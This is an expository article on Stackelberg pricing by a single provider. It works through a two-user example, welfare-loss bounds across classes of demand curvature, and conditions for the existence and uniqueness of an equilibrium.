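# Stackelberg Pricing by a Single Provider: Equilibrium and the Gap from the Joint Optimum

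## The pricing game, its equilibrium and the joint optimum

Stackelberg pricing is a game-theoretic model in which a single seller, the leader, announces a price and buyers, the followers, then decide how much to buy. Economists and network engineers use it to study markets such as a manufacturer quoting a wholesale price to a shop or a network operator charging for bandwidth. The seller maximizes its own profit and each buyer seeks the best deal for itself, so their combined payoff is usually lower than a fully informed central planner could achieve. The size of the gap depends on costs, demand and the kinds of price the seller can charge.

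### Users, provider and demand

A single provider sells a service to a set of users and can supply any quantity at a constant marginal cost of c per unit. User i gets a benefit uᵢ(x), measured in money, from x units, and each further unit adds less benefit than the one before. The provider moves first and commits to a price p per unit, the same for everyone. Each user sees p and picks a quantity xᵢ. User i's payoff is uᵢ(xᵢ) − p·xᵢ, and the provider's is (p − c) times the total quantity sold. In the basic version, the provider knows every benefit function, and no user's purchase affects another user's benefit.

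A user who can buy any amount buys until marginal benefit falls to the price p, or buys nothing if even the first unit is worth less than p. The user's best response to each price traces out the user's demand curve. Because marginal benefit falls as the user buys more, there is exactly one best quantity at each price, and the provider doesn't have to guess how a user will choose between equally good quantities.

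Suppose a provider with marginal cost 2 sells to two users. A user who buys x units gets a benefit of a·x − x²/2, where a is 10 for user 1 and 6 for user 2. Marginal benefit is a − x, so a user facing price p buys a − p units, or none if p is above a. At a price of 4, user 1 buys 6 units and user 2 buys 2. At a price of 7, user 1 buys 3 and user 2 buys none.

The same rule holds in more elaborate models. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a user who pays by the token for the reasoning that a language model generates before it answers. More reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer, with diminishing returns, but also makes the user wait longer. A user who can choose any amount of reasoning stops where the accuracy gained from one more token is worth the token price p, which the provider collects, plus the cost of the extra delay d, which it does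 not. If v is the value of a correct answer, A is the most accuracy that reasoning can add, and b is the rate at which that gain runs out, the user buys (1/b)·ln(vAb/(p + d)) tokens when vAb is greater than p + d, and none otherwise.

### Solving the game backwards

The provider sets its price before the users respond, but backward induction solves the game in reverse order. As Cachon and Netessine (2012) explain in *Game Theory in Supply Chain Analysis*, this means finding the follower's best response to every decision the leader might make, then choosing the leader's most profitable decision given those responses. Here, the users' best responses to a price p add up to total demand D(p), so the provider maximises (p − c)·D(p) over p alone.

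In the example, at any price below 6, both users buy and total demand is 16 − 2p. Profit is then (p − 2)(16 − 2p), which peaks at p = 5. At that price the provider sells 5 units to user 1 and 1 unit to user 2, takes in 30, spends 12 on supplying them and keeps 18. At prices from 6 to 10, only user 1 buys, and profit is (p − 2)(10 − p). This is highest at p = 6, where it equals 16, so 5 is the best price overall.

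The provider stops there because raising the price slightly would not increase its profit. An increase of a tiny amount ε earns ε more on each of the 6 units that users still buy, a gain of 6ε. But the provider also loses 2ε units of sales, each with a markup of 3, for a loss of 6ε. In general, the provider's best price satisfies D(p) = (p − c)·|D′(p)| wherever demand is smooth, where |D′(p)| is the number of units lost per unit of price increase.

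User 1 would have paid up to 37.5 for 5 units and pays 25, a surplus of 12.5. User 2 would have paid up to 5.5 for 1 unit and pays 5, a surplus of 0.5. Total consumer surplus is 13. The price of 5, together with the users' demand curves, is the Stackelberg equilibrium of the example.

The equilibrium includes what users would do at every price, including prices the provider never charges, and this rules out bluffing. Suppose both users announce that they will buy nothing at any price above 3. A provider who believed them would charge 3, sell 7 units to user 1 and 3 units to user 2, and earn 10. Neither side could then gain by changing its plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because at a price of 5 user 1 would lose 12.5 by refusing to buy. As Cachon and Netessine recount, Reinhard Selten introduced the subgame-perfect equilibrium in 1965 to separate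 credible threats from empty ones. It requires every plan to still be worth carrying out when its turn comes, and backward induction produces plans that meet this requirement.

### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose instead that the provider names a price at the same moment as the users name their quantities, and that users must pay whatever price comes up. The model then breaks down almost completely. Take any positive total quantity. With that quantity fixed, the provider always earns more by charging more, so no price is high enough to be its best reply, and no outcome with trade can be an equilibrium. What remains is a set of equilibria in which nothing happens: the provider asks 10 or more, both users buy nothing, and neither side can improve on zero alone. (A legal ceiling on the price changes this a little. With a cap of 9 the provider charges 9, user 1 buys one unit and profit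 is 7.)

Moving first helps because it commits the provider to a price. Once the provider has fixed the price at 5, a user who buys a fifth unit knows what it will cost. Without that commitment, a provider with orders for 6 units would want to charge more, and users who foresee this would not order. In practice, published tariffs and signed contracts provide the commitment, and the basic model assumes they hold.

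Cachon and Netessine point out that a leader can always choose its action from the simultaneous-move equilibrium, and the follower will then respond as before, so moving first never leaves the leader worse off. They add that this advantage can vanish if new information arrives after the leader has moved. The follower can end up better or worse off from moving second. Here the users' surplus rises from 0 to 13, and the provider's profit rises from 0 to 18.

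### Welfare and the joint optimum

Welfare is the provider's profit plus the users' net benefit. When we add the two, every payment appears once as revenue and once as expense, and the price drops out:

(p·X − c·X) + (u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) − p·X) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) − c·X, where X = x₁ + x₂.

A price therefore affects welfare only through the quantities users buy, though it also determines who gets the money. The joint optimum is the allocation that maximizes welfare. The planner finds it with the same kind of rule a user follows, giving each user more as long as the next unit is worth more to that user than it costs to supply. At the optimum, every user's marginal benefit therefore equals c.

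Users set marginal benefit equal to the price. If the price is c, they therefore choose the jointly optimal quantities without a planner, even though each considers only their own payoff. In the example, c is 2, the users buy 8 and 4 units, and welfare is 40.

| | Equilibrium | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 | 2 |
| Units bought by user 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Units bought by user 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Provider's profit | 18 | 0 |
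| Surplus of user 1 | 12.5 | 32 |
| Surplus of user 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Welfare | 31 | 40 |

The efficiency ratio, welfare at equilibrium divided by welfare at the joint optimum, is 31/40 = 0.775. The welfare loss of 9 comes from units that are worth more than their cost of 2 but that nobody buys at a price of 5. Each user buys 3 fewer units than at the joint optimum. The first of these units is worth almost 3 more than it costs and the last barely more than it costs, so each user's shortfall reduces welfare by 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5.

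Cutting the price to 2 would reduce the provider's profit by 18 and make the users 27 better off. The users could compensate the provider in full and still gain 9, but a single price per unit gives them no way to make that payment. At the joint optimum, the provider also could not pay for a building or a cable whose cost does not depend on sales, because it earns nothing when the price equals marginal cost.

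The ratio of 0.775 is close to what the simplest linear case gives. *Online Learning in Supply-Chain Games* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2022) studies a supplier who sets a wholesale price and a retailer who then decides how much stock to order before knowing demand. In one worked case, demand is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the retailer's order falls linearly as the wholesale price rises. The supplier sets the wholesale price midway between its own cost and the retail price. The retailer then orders half the quantity that would be best for the two firms together, and their joint expected profit is 3/4 of the maximum. The paper reports the inverse, 4/3, which is usually called the price of anarchy.

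The ratio in the running example is slightly above 3/4 because its users differ. With two identical users with a = 8, the price would still be 5 and the loss would still be 9, but the optimum would be 36, so the ratio would be exactly 0.75. Replacing them with the example's two users, one with a higher a and one with a lower a, adds 4 to the optimum and leaves the loss unchanged. Nonlinear demand can move the ratio much further in either direction.

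The gap comes from the provider's aim, which differs between the two columns of the table, and not from the use of prices, since a price of 2 leads to the joint optimum. *Technology Choices and Pricing Policies in Public and Private Wireless Networks* (2010) compares the two aims in the same leader-follower game, with the same wireless network and users. In one case a benevolent provider maximises social welfare, and in the other a selfish provider maximises revenue, with costs covered in both.

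The gap in the running example requires a provider that cares only about profit and has no competitors. In *Competition of Wireless Providers for Atomic Users* (2010), several providers each set a price to maximise their own revenue, and the game has a unique equilibrium, which coincides with the social optimum. The equilibrium prices equal the Lagrange multipliers of the planner's problem, which measure the value of one more unit of each provider's limited capacity. *On Competing Wireless Service Providers* (2009) also interprets the multipliers as prices, but notes that a user who finds two networks equally attractive at those prices has no reason to split demand between them in the right proportion, so the networks have to arrange the split. A user who faces a single network has one best quantity and needs no such help. In both models, competition keeps revenue-seeking providers from creating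 a gap.

### From a duopoly in quantities to a posted price

Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist, published the leader-follower idea in 1934 in a book that was not available in full in English until much later, as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (von Stackelberg, 2011). He studied a duopoly, in which two firms sell the same good. Each firm, including the leader, chose how much to produce rather than what price to charge, and the market price fell as their combined output rose. In 1838, Antoine Augustin Cournot had analysed the version in which both firms choose at the same time.

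Salas (2024), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, works out both versions. If the price starts 12 above the firms' marginal cost and falls by 1 for each unit produced, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16 under Cournot's rules. If one firm commits first, it makes 6 units and earns 18, while the other cuts back to 3 units and earns 9. Commitment raises the leader's profit here too, but it lowers the follower's, whereas users in the pricing game would much rather follow than face an uncommitted seller.

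Stackelberg doubted that his duopoly would be stable. Wako and Ohta's *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations* summarises his view that the follower earns less and will eventually try to lead, so neither firm keeps its role permanently. This concern matters less when the leader is a seller and the followers are its many customers, because a household cannot easily start dictating prices to its network operator. It still matters somewhat when a buyer is large. Cachon and Netessine cite work on supply chains in which the retailer sets the wholesale price and the supplier responds.

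Others kept the order of moves and changed what the leader chooses. In *A Stackelberg Network Game with a Large Number of Followers*, Başar and Srikant (2002) let one service provider set a price for bandwidth while many users choose how fast to send data, and prove that the equilibrium is unique. *The History of the Static Equilibrium Dominant Firm Price Leadership Model* traces the idea of a dominant firm facing a fringe of small rivals back to a 1906 seminar by Karl Forchheimer. Mathematicians took the bilevel problem from Stackelberg, an optimisation problem that has another party's optimisation problem among its constraints. The economist Eric Maskin, praising the translation of von Stackelberg's book, remarked that the model had anticipated subgame-perfect equilibrium by many years.

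### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that their retailer has exactly one best order at any positive wholesale price, for every demand distribution that satisfies a few mild conditions. Simulation could not establish this, because it can only test some of those distributions. The proof does not show whether shopkeepers order stock this way.

Gundogan and colleagues used simulations to estimate the size of these effects. They ran two small reasoning models on five sets of mathematics and science questions, fitted the curve that links accuracy to tokens, and used it to compute equilibrium prices. The curve is based on measurements, but the user's response to price is still modelled by a formula, so the computed prices are only as reliable as that formula.

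In a laboratory experiment, people make the decisions that the theory derives by formula. The experimenter assigns the costs and benefits and pays participants accordingly, so the joint optimum is known exactly and the efficiency ratio can be calculated directly from the trades. People may depart from the theory in cases like the running example, where at a price of 5, user 2 gains 0.5 from a unit on which the provider makes 3. A person in user 2's position might well refuse the deal out of annoyance. It is unclear how well refusals over small stakes in a laboratory predict what a firm's purchasing department would do.

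Market data record real purchases, but the benefit functions and usually the marginal cost are unobserved. Suppose a researcher observes only a price of 5 and total sales of 6. If sales fall by 2 units for each increase of 1 in the price, a profit-maximising provider must have a marginal cost of 2, and the welfare loss is 9. If sales fall by 3 units instead, the provider's marginal cost would be 3 and the loss 6. To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs to see the price change for a reason unrelated to demand, and must also either assume that the provider was maximising profit or find its costs another way.

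## How far one price per unit falls short of the joint optimum

When one user's purchase doesn't affect another user and everyone pays the same price, the welfare loss depends only on marginal cost c and total demand D(p). Consumer surplus at a price p is the area under the demand curve at all prices above p, because cutting the price by a cent saves users a cent on every unit they buy. Welfare at the joint optimum is the area under the same curve at all prices above c. The loss is that optimal welfare minus the sum of profit and consumer surplus.

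### The markup rule

The provider's best price satisfies D(p) = (p − c)·|D′(p)|. Elasticity, the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%, equals p·|D′(p)|/D(p). Dividing both sides of the condition by p·|D′(p)| therefore gives

(p − c)/p = 1/elasticity.

Economists call the left-hand side, the share of the price that is markup, the Lerner index. In the running example, the provider charges 5, sells 6 units and sells 2 fewer units for each increase of 1 in the price. Elasticity is therefore 5 × 2/6 = 5/3, and the markup of 3 is 3/5 of the price, the reciprocal of the elasticity.

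Under this rule, the best price is the one at which a small increase raises the markup and lowers sales by the same percentage. At a price of 5, a 1% increase raises the markup by 1.67% and lowers sales by 1.67%. At 4, it would raise the markup by 2% and lower sales by only 1%, so the provider should charge more. At 5.50, it would raise the markup by about 1.6% and lower sales by 2.2%, so the provider should charge less.

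A provider with a positive marginal cost never sets a price where elasticity is below 1, because raising the price would bring in more revenue and leave fewer units to supply. The rule gives the price directly only when elasticity is the same at every price, and elasticity usually changes along the demand curve. If elasticity is always 2, the provider charges twice marginal cost, and if it is always 1.5, the provider charges three times marginal cost.

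The welfare loss depends on the shape of the demand curve between the equilibrium price and marginal cost, not only on its elasticity at the equilibrium price. Two demand curves can pass through the same point with the same slope, and so lead to the same price, sales and profit, but have different welfare losses because they curve differently below that price.

### Curvature and the efficiency ratio

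Anderson and Renault (1999), in *Efficiency and surplus bounds in Cournot competition*, work out this dependence for firms that choose quantities. For a single firm, choosing a quantity is equivalent to choosing a price. Anderson and Renault measure the curvature of demand by a number ρ (rho), using a family of curves in which demand raised to the power ρ is linear in price. A larger ρ means more concave demand. Linear demand has ρ = 1. As ρ approaches 0, demand becomes exponential, so each increase of 1 in the price reduces sales by the same percentage. Demand with constant elasticity ε is proportional to p to the power −ε, so ρ = −1/ε.

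Let p* be the provider's price, Q its sales and m = p* − c its markup. The curve in the family that leads to this outcome is

D(p) = Q·[1 + ρ(p* − p)/m]^(1/ρ).

In the running example, the price is 5, sales are 6 and the markup is 3. At a price equal to the marginal cost of 2, users would buy 10.4 units if ρ were 2, 12 if it were 1, 16.3 if it were 0 and 24 if it were −1/2. An observer who saw only small price changes around 5 would struggle to tell these demand curves apart.

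Adding up demand over the relevant prices, and writing π = mQ for profit, gives a consumer surplus of π/(1 + ρ) and an optimal welfare of π(1 + ρ)^(1/ρ). (Consumer surplus is infinite if ρ is −1 or lower, so the formulas need ρ above −1.) Dividing equilibrium welfare by optimal welfare gives the efficiency ratio:

[π + π/(1 + ρ)] / [π(1 + ρ)^(1/ρ)] = (2 + ρ)/(1 + ρ)^(1 + 1/ρ).

The table splits optimal welfare into the part the provider earns, the part users keep and the part nobody gets.

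| Demand curve | ρ | Profit | Consumer surplus | Lost | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity of 1.25 | −0.8 | 13% | 67% | 20% | 0.802 |
| Constant elasticity of 2 | −0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.750 |
| Exponential | 0 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 2/e ≈ 0.736 |
| Linear | 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.750 |
| Fourth power of demand linear in price | 4 | 67% | 13% | 20% | 0.802 |

The ratio varies little. Anderson and Renault prove that, with one seller, the proportional loss rises with ρ up to 0 and falls after that. Exponential demand (ρ = 0) is therefore the worst case in the family, and the loss never exceeds about 26% of the optimum. The rows for linear demand and a constant elasticity of 2 both give exactly 0.75 because replacing 1 + ρ by its reciprocal swaps the provider's share with the users' share and leaves the lost share unchanged.

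The ratio approaches 1 at both ends of the family, for different reasons. When ρ is very large, nearly all units are worth about the same to users, so the provider can charge close to that value without losing many sales. When ρ is close to −1, the provider charges many times its marginal cost, but a few units are worth so much more than the price that consumer surplus far exceeds the loss from the high price. The second case is somewhat doubtful because it depends on what users would pay at prices far above any that a seller has charged.

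Ordinary price data do contain one sign of demand curvature, which is how much of a cost increase the provider passes on. Within the family, a provider whose marginal cost rises slightly passes on a fraction 1/(1 + ρ) of the increase. That is half the increase under linear demand, all of it under exponential demand and twice the increase under a constant elasticity of 2. Anderson and Renault cite work by Besley and Rosen in which sales taxes raised the prices of bananas, bread and shampoo by more than the tax, which would point to a negative ρ. However, pass-through depends on curvature near the current price, and the demand curve may have a different curvature closer to marginal cost.

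### Guarantees for concave and log-concave demand

Real demand may not belong to this family, but the general shape of the curve can still limit the loss. Suppose first that demand is concave, meaning that each equal price increase reduces sales by at least as much as the one before. A concave curve never rises above its tangents. By the provider's pricing condition, the tangent at the equilibrium price p* falls by Q/m units for each increase of 1 in the price. Marginal cost is m below p*, so the tangent is Q units higher there. Users therefore buy at most 2Q units when the price equals marginal cost, and the loss is at most a triangle of area mQ/2, or half of profit.

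The efficiency ratio is profit plus consumer surplus, divided by the same sum plus the loss. It is lowest when the loss is as large as possible, at half the profit, and consumer surplus is zero, which gives 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The ratio reaches this limit if users buy 16 − 2p units at any price p up to 5 and nothing above 5. The provider again charges 5 and earns 18, but now no unit is worth more than 5 to anyone, so users gain nothing. The loss is still 9, so the ratio is 18/27 = 2/3.

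Johari and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *Efficiency Loss in Cournot Games*, prove that 2/3 is the floor for concave demand even if the provider's marginal cost rises with output. They also note that combining Anderson and Renault's formulas gives a weaker guarantee, only 1/2 for a single seller. It is weaker because it pairs the largest possible optimum, twice the profit, with the smallest possible consumer surplus, zero. No concave demand curve has both, because the optimum is twice the profit only when consumer surplus is half the profit.

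Log-concave demand is a wider class, in which the logarithm of demand is concave. It includes every concave curve and also the exponential. The same argument works with the logarithm of demand, which now lies below its own tangent, so the limiting curve is the exponential that touches demand at the equilibrium price:

D(p) ≤ Q·e^((p* − p)/m) at every price.

At a price equal to marginal cost, users buy at most e·Q units, about 2.7 times current sales. The area under the exponential between c and p* is (e − 1)π, so subtracting the profit π leaves a loss of at most (e − 2)π, or about 72% of profit. In the worst case, demand follows the exponential up to the provider's price and drops to zero above it. Users then get no surplus, and the ratio of total surplus to the joint optimum is 1/(e − 1), about 0.58.

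Log-concave demand also matters in auction theory. If a seller has one item and one potential buyer whose value it does not know, the probability that the buyer's value exceeds p plays the role of demand at p. Auction theorists say that values have a monotone hazard rate when this demand is log-concave, so the floor of 1/(e − 1) applies to such a sale as well. More elaborate selling methods do not help both sides at once when there is only one buyer. Babaioff, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms*, prove that, for a class of values that includes these, every Pareto-optimal way of selling to one buyer is a single posted price. (A method is Pareto-optimal if no other makes one side better off without hurting the other.)

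Under log-concave demand, the provider earns at least 1/e, or 37%, of the welfare a planner could create. The provider's share is lowest when demand is a full exponential, where users keep as much as the provider earns. A different demand curve gives the lowest welfare relative to the optimum. *Competition Complexity in Multi-Item Auctions* (2025) extends the 1/e guarantee to a seller with several items and one buyer, whether the seller prices the items separately or as a single bundle.

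Applying the cut-off construction to any ρ above −1 gives the efficiency ratio a floor of (1 + ρ)/[(1 + ρ)^(1 + 1/ρ) − 1]. For demand no more convex than a curve with a constant elasticity of 2, the floor is 1/2. At ρ = −0.9 it is 0.34, and it tends to zero as ρ approaches −1. Without the cut-off, the curve with ρ = −0.9 has an efficiency ratio of 0.85, so the ratio depends mainly on whether some users value the service far above the provider's price.

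*Price Competition in Networked Markets* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2018) states its conditions in terms of inverse demand, which gives the value of each successive unit, from the most valuable down. With one monopolist, it finds a floor of 2/3 for concave inverse demand. This matches the result above, since a falling curve is concave exactly when its inverse is. For log-concave inverse demand, however, the floor is 1/2 rather than 0.58, because this is a different class from log-concave demand. Suppose a provider has no costs, and users value the first unit at 1/e ≈ 0.37 and, beyond that, the x-th unit at e^(−x). The provider sells one unit at 0.37 and keeps all the gain. The unsold units are together worth another 0.37, so the gain is half the joint optimum.

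### Convex demand and users who drop out

If demand is convex, the tangent argument reverses, and the loss can exceed half of profit. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2011), in *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand*, measure how strongly the curve bends by a ratio r, which is the steepness of inverse demand at the equilibrium divided by the steepness of the straight line from the equilibrium point to the optimum. For one seller, they prove that the efficiency ratio is at least 3/(3 + r).

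With constant marginal cost, r has a simple meaning. The pricing condition makes the steepness at the equilibrium m/Q, and the straight line falls by m over the units missing from the equilibrium, so r is the number of missing units per unit sold. The bound then takes two steps to derive. A convex curve lies below the straight line that joins two of its points, so the loss is at most a triangle worth rπ/2. It also lies above its tangent, so consumer surplus is at least π/2. Putting these together gives

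(π + π/2)/(π + π/2 + rπ/2) = 3/(3 + r).

For linear demand, r is 1 and the bound of 3/4 is exact. The bound loosens as the demand curve bends more. For exponential demand, r is e − 1, about 1.72, and the bound is 0.64, while the true ratio is 0.736. Tsitsiklis and Xu report 0.525 for this case, using a cruder version of the bound that compares the steepness at the two ends of the interval and does not require knowing either quantity.

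Total demand can be convex even when every user's own demand is linear. In the running example, total demand falls by 2 units for each increase of 1 in the price while both users buy, but by only 1 unit once the price passes 6 and user 2 drops out. This kink makes total demand convex and not log-concave, so the floors of 2/3 and 0.58 do not apply, but the bound for convex demand does. Users buy 6 units at equilibrium and 12 at the optimum, so r is 1 and the floor is 0.75, just under the actual 0.775.

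A small change in user 2 makes the outcome much worse. Suppose user 2's a is 5 instead of 6. If the provider served both users, its best price would be 4.75 and it would earn about 15.1. By charging 6 and selling only to user 1, it earns 16, so it gives up on user 2. Welfare is then 16 + 8 = 24, while the optimum is 32 + 4.5 = 36.5, and the efficiency ratio falls from 0.775 to 0.66. User 1 now buys less as well, 4 units instead of 5, simply because another customer became slightly less keen. With one price for everyone, users who do not affect one another's benefits still affect one another through the price. (The two prices tie when user 2's a is about 5.3, a complication for the uniqueness of equilibrium.)

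Tsitsiklis and Xu also show that adding suppliers does not always reduce the loss. In their example, inverse demand is 1 − q, one supplier has no costs and nine others have a marginal cost of about 0.30. If all ten collude to maximise joint profit, only the cheapest produces, and the efficiency ratio is 3/4. If each chooses its own quantity, total output rises, but the nine expensive suppliers produce half of it. Their extra costs outweigh the benefit of the higher output, so the ratio falls to 56/81 (about 0.69).

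### Demand for which no floor exists

Without some restriction on the shape of demand, the efficiency ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose supply costs nothing and each user in a population of total size 1 wants one unit. For every p from 1 to H, a fraction 1/p of users value the unit at p or more, and nobody values it above H. Demand at price p is then min(1, 1/p) up to H and zero beyond.

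At any price p from 1 to H, the provider sells 1/p units and earns 1. If it charges H, it sells only to the fraction 1/H of users who value the service at exactly H. They gain nothing, so welfare equals the provider's revenue of 1. The planner would serve everyone, which gives welfare of 1 + ln H, the area under the demand curve. Prices below 1 contribute 1 to that area, and prices from 1 to H contribute ln H. The efficiency ratio is therefore 1/(1 + ln H), which is 0.30 if H is 10, 0.13 if H is 1,000 and 0.07 if H is a million.

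The provider earns just as much by charging 1, in which case everyone buys and no value is lost, so without a marginal cost the choice of H depends on how the provider breaks the tie. Even a tiny marginal cost c makes H the better price, because profit at price p becomes 1 − c/p, which rises with p up to H. Selling to a few users at a very high price brings in the same revenue, and the provider has fewer units to pay for.

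*Incentive-Compatible Collusion-Resistance via Posted Prices* (2024) gives a version with no marginal cost. Demand is 1/(1 + p) up to a price limit T, so revenue, p/(1 + p), always rises with the price and the provider charges T. If T is 999, the provider earns just under 1 while the optimum is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so the ratio is 0.14. This demand curve satisfies regularity, the standard condition that marginal revenue never rises as sales grow. Regularity makes the provider's problem easy to solve, but it does not limit how much welfare is lost at the price the provider chooses. Below their limits, both curves behave like the curve with ρ = −1, where the floor in the ρ family reaches zero.

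A guarantee is possible again if we can cap both how much users want and how much they would pay. The provider's profit π at its chosen price must be at least what it would earn at any other, so demand at each price p is at most π/(p − c). *Surplus Bounds in Cournot Monopoly and Competition* (Condorelli and Szentes, 2020) uses this fact to find every outcome consistent with such caps. Let M be the profit from selling the largest quantity users could want at the highest value any of them has. For one seller, the optimum is then at most π·[1 + ln(M/π)]. In the running example, users want at most 12 units at marginal cost and value none above 10, so M is 12 × (10 − 2) = 96. Profit is 18, so the optimum is at most 48.1 and the ratio is at least 0.37. This is far below the true 0.775, but it requires no knowledge of the demand curve between those limits.

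### What users lose and who gains it

The efficiency ratio weights money equally whoever holds it, so it cannot show how the provider's pricing affects the users. Compared with marginal-cost pricing, users lose an amount equal to the provider's profit plus the welfare loss, which is 18 + 9 = 27 in the running example. User 1 loses 19.5 of a surplus of 32 (61%), and user 2 loses 7.5 of 8 (94%).

Two markets with the same efficiency ratio can divide the gains differently. The ratio is 0.75 both under linear demand and under a constant elasticity of 2, but users keep a quarter of the optimum in the first case and half in the second. The share of users' losses that benefits nobody is a third under linear demand and half under constant elasticity. A regulator who cares mainly about users would worry more about the market with linear demand, while one who cares only about total welfare would treat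 the two alike.

Condorelli and Szentes show that little can be inferred about this division from profit alone. In the example with demand min(1, 1/p) and H = 10, the optimum is 3.3 and the provider earns 1, the lowest profit possible for any demand curve with the same optimum and the same limits on quantity and value. Other such curves can give the provider any profit from 1 to 3.3, and at each level of profit the rest can go entirely to users, be entirely wasted, or be split between the two in any proportion.

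Knowing something about the curvature of demand narrows the range. The bounds of Anderson and Renault imply that if demand is at least as concave as an exponential and at least as convex as a straight line, the loss is between 50% and 72% of profit, and consumer surplus is between 50% and 100% of profit. A provider earning a profit of 18 would then cause a loss of 9 to 12.9 and leave users with a surplus of 9 to 18. Many empirical estimates of the cost of monopoly assume a linear or constant-elasticity demand curve, which fixes these proportions before any data are used.

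How the gains are divided can also affect whether the service exists. Suppose the provider in the running example must first spend 25 on a cable. It would earn only 18 from sales, so it does not build, even though trade at a price of 5 would create welfare of 31. Anderson and Renault observe that this problem is small when demand is very concave, because the provider then captures most of the surplus. The problem is severe when demand is very convex. With a constant elasticity of 2, consumer surplus is twice the profit, so the provider turns down every project whose fixed cost is between one and three times its profit from sales, even though each would raise welfare.

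## When an equilibrium exists and when it is unique

The efficiency ratios above rely on the provider having a best price, and most of them rely on it having only one. The provider may not have a best price when a user is exactly indifferent between buying and not buying, and it may have several even when every user has a linear demand curve.

### From best responses to a best price

Backward induction starts with the users. Each user has exactly one best quantity at every price if the benefit function is continuous and strictly concave, meaning that each further unit adds less benefit than the one before, and if the user can buy any amount from zero up to some maximum.

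When the user has only one best quantity at each price, that quantity changes continuously with the price. Take a sequence of prices approaching p, and suppose the user's best quantities at those prices approach x. (Quantities have an upper limit, so some subsequence of them always converges.) At each price in the sequence, the user does at least as well with the chosen quantity as with any alternative. Benefits and bills change continuously, so the same comparison holds in the limit, and x is a best quantity at p. Since there is only one best quantity at p, the user's choice cannot jump there.

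Total demand D(p) is a sum of continuous functions, so the provider's profit (p − c)·D(p) is also continuous. The provider has no reason to charge less than c, and if nobody buys above some price, it has no reason to charge more than that. A continuous function on a closed, bounded interval attains a maximum, so a best price exists. In the running example, the interval runs from 2 to 10. Profit is zero at both ends and positive in between, so the best price lies strictly inside.

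The provider facing demand of 1/(1 + p) in the previous section had a best price only because demand stopped at T. Without that limit, its revenue would keep rising towards 1 as the price rose. A price at which demand stops is sufficient but not necessary. With a constant elasticity of 2, someone buys at every price, but profit shrinks towards zero as the price rises, so the provider can ignore very high prices and the argument still holds.

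The reasoning about limits is a special case of the maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959. Salas states it for a decision-maker whose payoff depends continuously on a choice and an outside parameter, and whose available choices form a nonempty, closed and bounded set that varies continuously with the parameter. The best attainable payoff then varies continuously, and the set of best choices is upper semicontinuous, meaning that when the parameter is close to p, every best choice is close to some choice that is best at p. If there is only one best choice at each parameter value, that choice varies continuously with the parameter. In the pricing game the parameter is the price and the choice is the quantity, so if each user's benefit function gives only one best quantity at each price, the provider's profit is continuous in the price.

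The theorem does not guarantee the converse property, lower semicontinuity, under which every best choice at p can be approached by best choices at nearby prices. Without strict concavity this property can fail, and then the provider may have no best price.

### A user who is indifferent

Suppose one user wants one unit and values it at v > c. The user buys at any price below v and refuses at any price above it. At a price of v, buying and refusing both give a payoff of zero, so both are best responses.

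If the user buys when indifferent, the provider charges v and earns v − c. If the user refuses when indifferent, the provider has no best price. With v = 10 and c = 2, a price of 9.90 earns 7.90 and 9.99 earns 7.99, but 10 earns nothing. The provider can improve on any price below 10 by raising it slightly. The same problem arises if the user tosses a coin at a price of 10. So the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the provider charges 10 and the user buys despite gaining nothing.

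The two ways of breaking the tie correspond to two general formulations of a bilevel problem. B(p) denotes the set of total quantities that are best responses to p.

- In the optimistic formulation, users settle ties in the provider's favour. The provider maximises, over p, the largest value of (p − c)·x among the quantities x in B(p).
- In the pessimistic formulation, users settle ties against the provider. The provider maximises, over p, the smallest value of (p − c)·x among the quantities x in B(p).

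Salas proves that an optimistic solution exists when the leader's choices form a closed and bounded set, both payoffs are continuous, and the follower's options satisfy the conditions of the maximum theorem. The follower's best responses are then upper semicontinuous in the leader's decision, so the set of all pairs of a leader's decision and a best response to it is closed and bounded, and the leader's continuous payoff attains its maximum on it. *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games* (Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya, 2026) extends the result to several followers who play a game among themselves and may each pursue several objectives.

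The pessimistic problem can fail to have a solution under the same conditions. Deepan and colleagues prove that some pair of decision and response attains the pessimistic value, but the leader may be unable to count on that response. In the example, prices of 9.90, 9.99 and so on, each with a purchase, converge to a price of 10 with a purchase. That pair earns the pessimistic value of 8, but the worst response to a price of 10 is a refusal. If the response set is also lower semicontinuous at the limiting decision, that decision solves the pessimistic problem. Deepan and colleagues show that this holds for most follower games, in a technical sense of "most". Their result helps the provider little, because the user's response is continuous at every price except 10, and the provider's own incentives lead to that price.

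The pessimistic version is also harder to solve. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes it as effectively a three-level problem, because the leader must find the worst of the follower's best responses to each decision before comparing decisions.

### How much the tie-break matters

In the one-unit example the two formulations have the same value, 8, and differ only in whether any price attains it. This is true of posted prices generally. Suppose x is a best response to p, and y is a best response to a lower price p′. The user weakly prefers x to y at p, and y to x at p′, so

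u(x) − p·x ≥ u(y) − p·y and u(y) − p′·y ≥ u(x) − p′·x.

Adding the two inequalities gives (p − p′)(y − x) ≥ 0, so y ≥ x. A tiny price cut therefore makes every user buy at least the largest quantity that was a best response before the cut. A provider whose users break ties against it can thus get as close as it likes to the optimistic profit by lowering the price slightly. If prices come in whole cents, a best price exists under either formulation, and the pessimistic provider in the example charges 9.99.

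This argument relies on the price being part of the user's payoff. In other bilevel problems, the leader may not control any term in the follower's payoff. If the follower is indifferent whatever the leader does, the optimistic and pessimistic values can be far apart.

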